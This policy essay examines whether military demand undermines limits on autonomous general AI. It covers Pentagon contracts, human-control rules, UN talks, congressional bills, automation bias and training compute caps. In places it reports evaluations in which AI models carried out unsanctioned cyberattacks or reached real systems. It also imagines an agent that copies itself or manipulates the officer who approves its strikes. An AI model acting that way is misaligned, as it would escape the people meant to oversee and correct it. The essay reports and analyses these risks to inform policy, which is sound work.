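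A separate evaluation suggests more modest abilities. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 17% of the hard ones, so Irregular also found a large improvement.

In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that China's top intelligence official has expressed similar concerns. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. As of September, however, nobody had seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes.

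A lead in AI cyber capabilities may not last long. AISI found that models anyone can download were closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that this doesn't predict whether such models will match the frontier's latest jumps.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has also fought Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over limits on military AI. The company had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited them by contract from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, drawing on the court's opinion.

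Hegseth's January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, a finding that allowed him to exclude it. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

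Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, in different courts. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

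The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations, but Anthropic argues that they conflict. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It argues that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

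Anthropic's two limits concerned what the Pentagon may do with Claude, and neither would have stopped it from using a fully autonomous general agent to plan supplies or break into foreign networks. A tool-only law would instead restrict the kind of AI it may use, so this dispute does not prove that the Pentagon will reject every limit on AI.

The phrase "any lawful use" still allows for limits set by law. Hegseth objected to a company setting the rules, and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who interviewed Kelly, made a related point when she said that a company's safety policy was functioning as a de facto rule of engagement. If Congress banned autonomous general AI and clearly included the armed forces, using it would no longer be lawful. Under Hegseth's own strategy, a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive only requirements that aren't in a statute. Limits that exist only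 in contracts or department policy look very fragile by comparison.

The appeals court's reasoning could make tool-only plans harder to carry out. Many of these plans expect developers to build limits into their systems, such as a shutdown control or a cap on how long an agent may run. If a supplier's power over its own model counts as a security risk, a developer that kept such a control could lose its military customers unless the law required every developer to have one.

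### Which demands need autonomous general AI?

These motives seem to call for quite different kinds of AI system, but they are grouped together in the claim that military demand defeats tool-only limits.

| Demand | What narrow systems or supervised general models can do | What would need autonomous general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work through jamming | Navigate, recognise a chosen target, finish the attack | Very little |
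| React in seconds | Stop missiles and drones | Running a whole battle without waiting for people |
| More drones per operator | Coordinate routes and timing | Choosing a group's aims and inventing new tactics |
| Replace missing staff | Drive, stand guard, draft and translate for a person to check | Replacing whole headquarters or teams of analysts |
| Cyber operations | Find flaws, and suggest steps for a person to approve | Planning and running whole operations alone |
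| Stay ahead of a rival | Only as much as the rival's own limits allow | Whatever the rival might have |

The first four demands account for most of the drones and nearly all the battlefield evidence. A government could accept a ban on autonomous general AI and still buy guidance kits, missile defences and drone groups.

Cyber operations are a harder case. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for about 15 hours without human help in a typical run, and the same model can write reports and analyse documents. It therefore comes much closer to combining strong autonomy, generality and intelligence than anything Aguirre could name in March 2025. An agency could try to train a model only for hacking and call it narrow, but that wouldn't be very reassuring, because a system that is good at breaking into computers may also be good at escaping the one it runs on.

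A cyber agent could remain a tool if a person approved each important step. If a typical run needed 50 approvals at ten minutes each, they would add a bit over eight hours to the 15 hours, which hardly matters in an espionage operation that lasts months. The approvals matter much more to an agency that wants to run a thousand operations at once, because each operation would need those eight hours from someone trained to judge it. Defenders have the strongest case for full autonomy, since an attacker's software may act before a person can complete a ten-minute review.

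Scher and colleagues' plan would freeze new training while letting people continue to use existing models. An intelligence service would lose future improvements, though it would keep AI that can already break into a hardened simulated network for $168. That makes the plan easier for agencies to accept, but also less protective than it sounds.

Fear of a rival is the only motive on the list that a treaty with inspections could directly reduce. Without inspections, this fear alone could defeat a tool-only limit, even if narrow systems met all the other needs.

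Armies also depend heavily on companies for general AI. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the Chinese government, develop China's most capable models, and Hegseth's 30-day rule depends on American companies continuing to release new models. A cap that bound only companies would therefore slow the Chinese and American armies until they trained their own models.

### Why commanders hesitate

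Commanders' oldest reason to distrust autonomy is that machines make mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The batteries' automation had wrongly classified friendly aircraft as threats, and the crews had little time to question it. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had run into it.

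General agents can fail in a worse way, by doing something nobody asked for. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer. An intelligence service that lost control of an agent in this way could expose a secret operation or attack an ally's network.

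Officers also worry about command, because a commander answers for what subordinates do and expects to be able to stop them. Kelly pointed out that rules of engagement protect American troops as well as civilians, and he thinks a person should stay in the loop whenever possible.

In CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found that many Chinese defence experts similarly doubted whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for war. The PLA has another reason for caution, because the Communist Party insists on controlling the army and would be unlikely to welcome a system that makes its own decisions.

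Better models should gradually reduce the worry about mistakes, but they may well increase the worry about command, because a more capable agent can do more before anyone notices and its plans are harder for an officer to judge. Armies therefore have a self-interested reason to want a limit on autonomous general AI. American policy is currently moving in the opposite direction. According to Defense One (2026), the "blockers" that Hegseth's strategy sets out to remove include "responsible AI" and ethical considerations.

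## Do human-control rules for lethal force and nuclear launch keep military AI a tool?

Human-control rules don't keep military AI a tool, because they apply only to particular decisions and don't restrict the rest of the system. An army could obey a rule that a person must order a nuclear launch or approve a strike, and still train a general agent to do almost everything else. Most of these rules are also weaker than they sound. The nuclear ones are mainly promises that a later government can drop, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons doesn't ban any weapons.

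### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this affirmation in their published accounts of the meeting. It isn't a treaty, it doesn't define control, and neither side can check whether the other complies. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI to watch for missiles, choose targets or advise the president.

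The United States' own policy is somewhat broader. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Including the information stage matters because a president who hears of an incoming attack may have only minutes to respond and has to rely on the warning system. A rule that covered only the launch order would let a machine judge whether a warning was real. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, made that judgment in September 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles on their way and he correctly concluded that it was a false alarm.

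Congress endorsed part of this policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The act states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 contains a stricter rule. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that it would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft doesn't stop AI from choosing the targets.

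The other nuclear states vary a lot:

- Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in promising human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions.
- Russia has made no comparable pledge about AI, though its doctrine reserves the decision for the president. It reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to let a small crew order retaliation if the leadership was dead.
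- India and Pakistan give the decision to command authorities chaired by their prime ministers, which isn't the same as a promise about AI.
- Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons.
- North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command. The law doesn't specify whether people or machines would launch the missiles.

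Governments give up fairly little by accepting human control of nuclear launch, because a strike needs very few decisions and every leader has enough staff to make them. A commitment to human control is still worth having, but it's weak evidence that armies would accept limits on AI that they use every day.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

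The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US government told other states in 2018 that the phrase doesn't require manual control of a weapon. A commander who decides where, when and why to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then finds its own target.

A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded. Many defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the ones that did had waivers. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, an official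 told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The 2023 version may not last much longer. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version seems to be public yet. The memorandum also calls for "rigorous oversight" of AI, though Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that it doesn't specify who would provide it. A week after Trump signed it, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgment.

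Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that Hegseth's January AI strategy had apparently already removed the requirement for human judgment. That probably overstates the strategy's legal effect, since Trump would hardly have ordered an update in June to a directive that no longer applied. But Human Rights Watch is right to treat the directive as fragile, because the executive can rewrite it at any time.

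The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities. This gap matters more for general AI, because cyber is the area where armed forces have the best reason to want a general agent. The directive is a Pentagon policy, so it doesn't apply to the CIA either.

Allied governments use different words for much the same idea. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, quotes Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases let whoever is judging the circumstances decide how much control is appropriate. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal, says, "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

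### The UN talks agreed to continue

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a deal.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) is a draft that a group of government experts has been negotiating. Under the December 2025 version, states would agree not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the laws of war. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. This resembles the protective allowance in the Biological Weapons Convention, and it would work just as badly for a trained model, because one copy is enough to make more.

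The text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, pointed out in a working paper that the next draft would ban weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft would also require weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A missile battery run by a general agent might well fail those requirements, because the agent's makers can't fully explain what it does. The same agent wouldn't have to meet them if it were used in a planning office.

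Turkey said in a statement recorded by the United Nations that the group's references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control over a weapon. It also opposes using the text as the basis for a treaty.

The review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide the next step. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate an agreement, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed launching the negotiations. By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*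 (2026) reports. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty.

The leading military powers have so far refused limits even on weapons that choose whom to kill. Because this forum works by consensus, its outcomes are better evidence of those powers' position than of how many states would accept limits. But their refusal may not predict how they would respond to tool-only plans. An autonomous drone doesn't threaten the government that owns it in the way that an uncontrollable general system would, so governments lack that self-interested reason to limit drones.

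### Bills that would bind the Pentagon

Several members of Congress want limits that a defence secretary couldn't rewrite. According to a summary on Congress Docket, the AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate human judgment and supervision".

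The Pentagon couldn't waive the first two. It could waive the third for a specific weapon for up to a year, and could then renew the waiver. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary national-security circumstances exist and that the weapon makes no more errors than trained operators would in equivalent conditions. Congress would hear about each waiver within five days.

The error-rate condition is stricter than it looks, at least if the Pentagon takes the statistics seriously. Suppose trained operators attack the wrong target once in 100 engagements. The machine would have to complete about 300 test engagements without an error before anyone could be 95% confident that it does no worse, and those tests would have to resemble a real war with an enemy trying to fool it. But the condition treats human judgment as only a matter of accuracy. Once a machine made fewer mistakes than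 soldiers, the only remaining requirement for removing them would be an emergency.

The bill reached the Senate on 17 March 2026. As of June, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), listed no co-sponsors and no further action.

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) is stricter. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select nuclear targets or to launch nuclear weapons. It would also forbid the Pentagon to "develop, procure, field, or employ" autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions.

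The exceptions match the narrow systems that militaries already rely on. A kit that guides a drone into a vehicle the pilot has chosen would count as semi-autonomous and stay legal. A ship's gun could keep shooting down missiles as long as sailors could stop it. But a group of drones that searched an area and attacked the soldiers it found would be illegal, because the drones would be choosing people as targets.

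Gillibrand's bill also covers "high-consequence" uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting and cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own networks. An official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each use in writing after testing and legal review. A named person or chain of command would have to be accountable for it and able in practice to turn it off. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice, but in extraordinary circumstances it could be notified as late as 48 hours after deployment.

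These provisions apply to operational deployment, which the bill defines to exclude testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment. The bill's reporting rules come closest to addressing general AI. Contractors would have to tell the Pentagon within seven days about worrying behaviour they hadn't already disclosed, such as deception, unauthorised action or automated research towards more powerful AI. After reporting it, they could keep building the model.

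The Senate referred Gillibrand's bill to the Armed Services Committee on 2 June. Eight days later the committee finished its draft of the annual defence act. The draft borrows mostly from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Liang explains that it would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and partly define the phrase. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft leaves out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

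NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is less positive about the draft, pointing out that it still doesn't detail what human judgment would look like. The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. Apparently neither had become law by November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the defence act by its Senate bill number.

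### The House amendment that limits what a system is

Unlike the other proposals, a June amendment to the House defence bill by Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina comes close to a tool-only rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains a spending ban that has nearly this effect, although its title refers to reviewing risks. Its first part requires the Pentagon to review catastrophic dangers from advanced AI, including loss of control.

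The ban would cover "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with more than 10²³ FLOP or above benchmark scores that the secretary would set. The Pentagon couldn't spend money to buy, develop or run such a system if it could do any of these things without human authorisation:

- substantially improve its own capabilities, again and again;
- resist shutdown, evade oversight or deceive the people in charge of it, whether or not it succeeds;
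- copy itself, move to new computers or acquire large resources;
- break into or damage critical infrastructure networks.

The ban would cover any system that was designed to do these things, had shown that it could, or could foreseeably be modified to do them. The amendment's wording is so broad that, read literally, it might rule out most of the leading general models that Hegseth wants his department to adopt, since at least one of them has already carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations. The Pentagon would therefore press for a narrow reading, and it would have some control over the result because the secretary would also define how much computing or money counts as "significant".

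The amendment restricts the Pentagon's budget directly, so it avoids the question of whether the government is a "person". But it doesn't affect the defense secretary's authority to conduct lawful foreign intelligence, and the National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so a cyber agent for spying abroad might escape the ban. The ban also doesn't cover the CIA or the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories.

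Foushee's proposal can take effect only if the final defence act includes it. But it shows that a drafter can use ordinary legal language and the budget to write a rule for armed forces about a system's capabilities.

### A draft red line for Google

Companies could set limits through their contracts before Congress acts. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a detailed proposal by a researcher who has since left Google DeepMind, sets two standards. One forbids profiling people from bulk data. The other forbids using the company's AI in any system that selects and attacks targets, unless a person exercises appropriate control over "each specific engagement decision".

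The framework defines control more carefully than most government texts do, requiring an identifiable person to form an independent judgment about the target and the risk to civilians. A system fails the standard if it recommends targets too quickly or in too many numbers for anyone to evaluate, even when a human is nominally in charge. The company would ask to see the legal analysis behind each use, and a neutral auditor would check compliance.

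A review body of seven senior staff would assess contracts but couldn't block them. Its power would come from a yearly report to employees on how often the leadership had overruled it. The author expected Google's cloud business to use any loophole to push deals through and the Pentagon to resist having terms at all, and so made concessions in advance. The proposal permits missile defence, logistics, research on autonomous systems, and cyber operations whose foreseeable effects stay within data and networks.

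One provision does limit the AI itself. For computers that the company can't monitor, such as a ministry's isolated network, it would supply only models with the general targeting and profiling abilities removed. The removal would have to be thorough enough that restoring them wouldn't be worth the effort. That may be hard with a very general model, which could use its other knowledge to work out how to choose targets.

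Google doesn't seem to have adopted the framework. The author published it after leaving the company, as a starting point for others, and writes that no major cloud provider has a comparable policy. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that adopted the framework would also risk losing its defence contracts.

### An army that obeys every rule

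Suppose the Pentagon trains a general agent with ten times the compute that Aguirre's cap allows. The agent analyses intelligence, plans campaigns, writes software and breaks into foreign networks. It also designs improved successors, which engineers switch on after each one passes their tests.

The agent never fires a weapon. When it finds a target, it sends an officer the evidence and an estimate of civilian harm. The officer takes ten minutes to decide and sometimes refuses. Every order to strike comes from the officer. No AI is involved in selecting nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons, and the agent doesn't monitor Americans.

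| Rule | What it governs | The Pentagon's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pledges | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Allowed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons, but not cyber capabilities | Allowed |
| Draft UN text | Autonomous weapons | Allowed |
| S. 4113 | Nuclear launch, autonomous lethal force, domestic monitoring | Allowed, with no need for a waiver |
| S. 4656 | Autonomous weapons and the use of AI in high-consequence work | Allowed if senior officials approve its deployment |
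| Draft Google framework | Attacks on targets, and profiling | Probably allowed |
| Foushee's amendment | Systems that could escape human control | Probably forbidden, except perhaps for foreign intelligence |
| Aguirre's cap | Training compute | Forbidden |
| The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training compute and some AI research | Forbidden |

The agent has strong autonomy, generality and intelligence, so it's autonomous general AI by any reasonable reading of Aguirre's test. None of the rules in the first six rows bars the Pentagon from building it. Conversely, the ship's gun would break a strict rule on human approval even though it's a tool.

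A defender of human-control rules could reasonably answer that a weak agent can't do much harm if it can't fire weapons itself. That argument is much less convincing for an agent that already has permission to break into computer networks, since it could copy itself to another machine or disable a power grid without asking the officer to approve a strike. The agent also chooses what the officer sees, so if it wanted a particular building destroyed, it could present a persuasive case for the strike.

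### Does the person who approves really decide?

Experiments suggest that even experts often accept bad advice from machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 80% to 20%.

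Suppose targeting software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Officers who caught errors at the same rate as the most experienced radiologists would let 54 of the wrong targets through, and officers who did as badly as the beginners would let 80 through. An officer may take a decision to kill more seriously than a radiologist in an experiment takes classifying an image, but the officer is also likely to have less time and worse information.

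Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested a decision to kill more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, 558 people saw a rapid series of images marked as friend or enemy, then decided from memory whether to fire a drone's missile at one of them. A robot or AI adviser then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants changed their minds most of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. They were civilians in a simulation with a deliberately hard memory task, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to trained officers.

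Training may help, but a little of it can make things worse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those with some knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which Horowitz had previously worked on, requires training for operators, but the results suggest that a short course might make sceptical soldiers overconfident in AI.

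The best-known evidence from a real war is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the checks often amounted to confirming that the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, humans approved the strikes but exercised very little judgment.

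Designers can make the approver think harder before accepting an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that participants relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it. Participants also liked these designs least, so a busy headquarters would probably switch them off.

As the AI improves, it also gets harder to justify a human approver on grounds of accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Even if removing the approver reduced errors, the military would lose someone who can refuse an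 unlawful order and answer for the result.

Careful approval doesn't have to take very much staff time. Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, which ten officers working eight hours a day could complete in 77 days.

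## What would a training compute cap mean for government supercomputers?

Unlike human-control rules, a training compute cap limits how much computing goes into a model, and governments own some of the fastest computers in the world. They have mostly used these computers to run simulations, which a well-written cap would not restrict, but the same machines could also train large AI models. El Capitan, which the United States built to simulate nuclear weapons, could exceed the strictest proposed limit in less than a day of training. An AI machine planned for a civilian laboratory near Chicago could exceed it in about three hours.

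### The proposed limits

The most detailed numbers are in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and in Aguirre's appendixes to Keep the Future Human.

| Plan | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The cluster must be in a declared, monitored facility |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring |
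| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training is banned |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in one fast cluster | The chips need regular permission to keep computing |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | Companies must register the training |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | Training is banned |
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Running a model this fast is banned |

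Scher and colleagues give "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster above the sixteen-chip line, which is very nearly right. Their formula multiplies a machine's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, so a computer that uses only 64-bit numbers crosses the line at about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A few of the slowest machines in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, might fall just below it. A government would have 120 days to declare its supercomputers above the line, and would then have to give two weeks' notice before moving any of their AI chips.

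Developers can train with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which chips process much faster than 16-bit ones. The draft counts each of these operations in full towards the limit, so a laboratory couldn't fit more operations under it by switching to shorter numbers.

### How long would a forbidden run take?

The calculation needs only four numbers:

time = FLOP limit ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

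Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training actually achieves. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data and for one another, so 40% is a reasonable figure. For a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents:

1. At full speed, the chips perform 100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ = 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
2. At 40% utilisation, that falls to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
3. Dividing 10²⁴ by this speed gives about 25,000 seconds, or 7 hours.
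4. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ is a thousand times higher, so reaching it takes about 290 days.

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran at 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard 64-bit test and 1.67 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on a test that mixes in shorter numbers, as AI training does. At the second speed, it would take about 17 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate needs no utilisation factor because the measured speed already accounts for the time chips spend waiting. El Capitan has 44,544 chips, according to Glenn Lockwood's reference page *El Capitan*, and AMD rates each at about 981 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would take 16 hours, which is close to the estimate from the measured speed.

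The Energy Department's newest AI machine is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) describes it as the first of the department's Genesis Mission supercomputers to go live. Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is a better test of the proposed caps because its builders have announced its size. It will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and a companion called Equinox will have 10,000.

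NVIDIA (2025) advertises "2,200 exaflops of AI performance" for the pair, or 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. Putting that figure straight into the formula would give the wrong answer. It works out to 20,000 trillion operations per second for each chip, which matches NVIDIA's rating for 4-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips zeros. At 16 bits, a Blackwell chip performs only about 2,500 trillion operations per second, an eighth as many.

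| Machine | Speed used (FLOP/s) | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice (US, planned) | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 290 days |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| Equinox (US) | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| LineShine (China) | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 4 years |
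| JUPITER (Germany) | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 4 years |

The speeds for El Capitan, LineShine and JUPITER come from the mixed test, and the others assume 40% utilisation. A real training run could easily take twice as long, especially on a machine whose staff had never done one, but every machine in the table could still exceed the draft treaty's limit within a few days.

Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would hardly affect most government supercomputers. El Capitan would have to spend almost two years on a single training run to reach it, and no weapons laboratory would give up the machine for that long. Only Solstice could plausibly reach the limit, in about four months.

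That margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would need about 10²⁶ a little over two years from now, and El Capitan could then train it in ten weeks. Aguirre would let an international agency lower his cap to compensate.

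Aguirre's cap on running speed would also limit how Solstice could be used. The machine's full 16-bit speed would be about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, two and a half times the cap, so the laboratory couldn't devote all of it to one model working on one problem. The machine could still serve thousands of scientists with unrelated questions, because Aguirre counts only the computing that contributes to a given series of outputs. But a large team of AI agents that pass results to one another would count as a single system.

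### What the laboratories do with them

The United States hasn't tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. The El Capitan supercomputer simulates how ageing warheads would behave, so officials can certify them without a test. Its unclassified sister machine, Tuolumne, runs climate and energy research, according to *El Capitan*, a short profile of the system. Other public supercomputers forecast the weather, model new materials and help design drugs.

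LineShine, in Shenzhen, kept first place in the November ranking of supercomputers by speed on the standard 64-bit test, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Unusually, it has no AI accelerators. Ma (2026), in *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, says that its ordinary processors handle both scientific computing and AI work. A treaty that counted only graphics chips would therefore miss LineShine, but the draft by Scher and colleagues would cover it because the draft includes any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI.

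AI is taking up more of this work. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Energy Department, which owns the American laboratories, runs it. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts the July launch of the mission's projects at $5 billion. Zhang also reports that the mission's head, Darío Gil, rejected claims that his office was diverting other research money to it.

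By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Many combine simulation with AI. One will build a virtual copy of an experimental fusion device, and another will use AI to speed up calculations in particle physics. A third will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models.

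The department calls this work "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science, an unfortunate name when members of Congress want to ban superintelligence. A model that predicts the shape of RNA is far too narrow to meet the usual definitions of superintelligence. Most of the October projects look like tool AI. Even the project that would let AI run particle accelerators by itself would give an autonomous, intelligent system a very narrow job.

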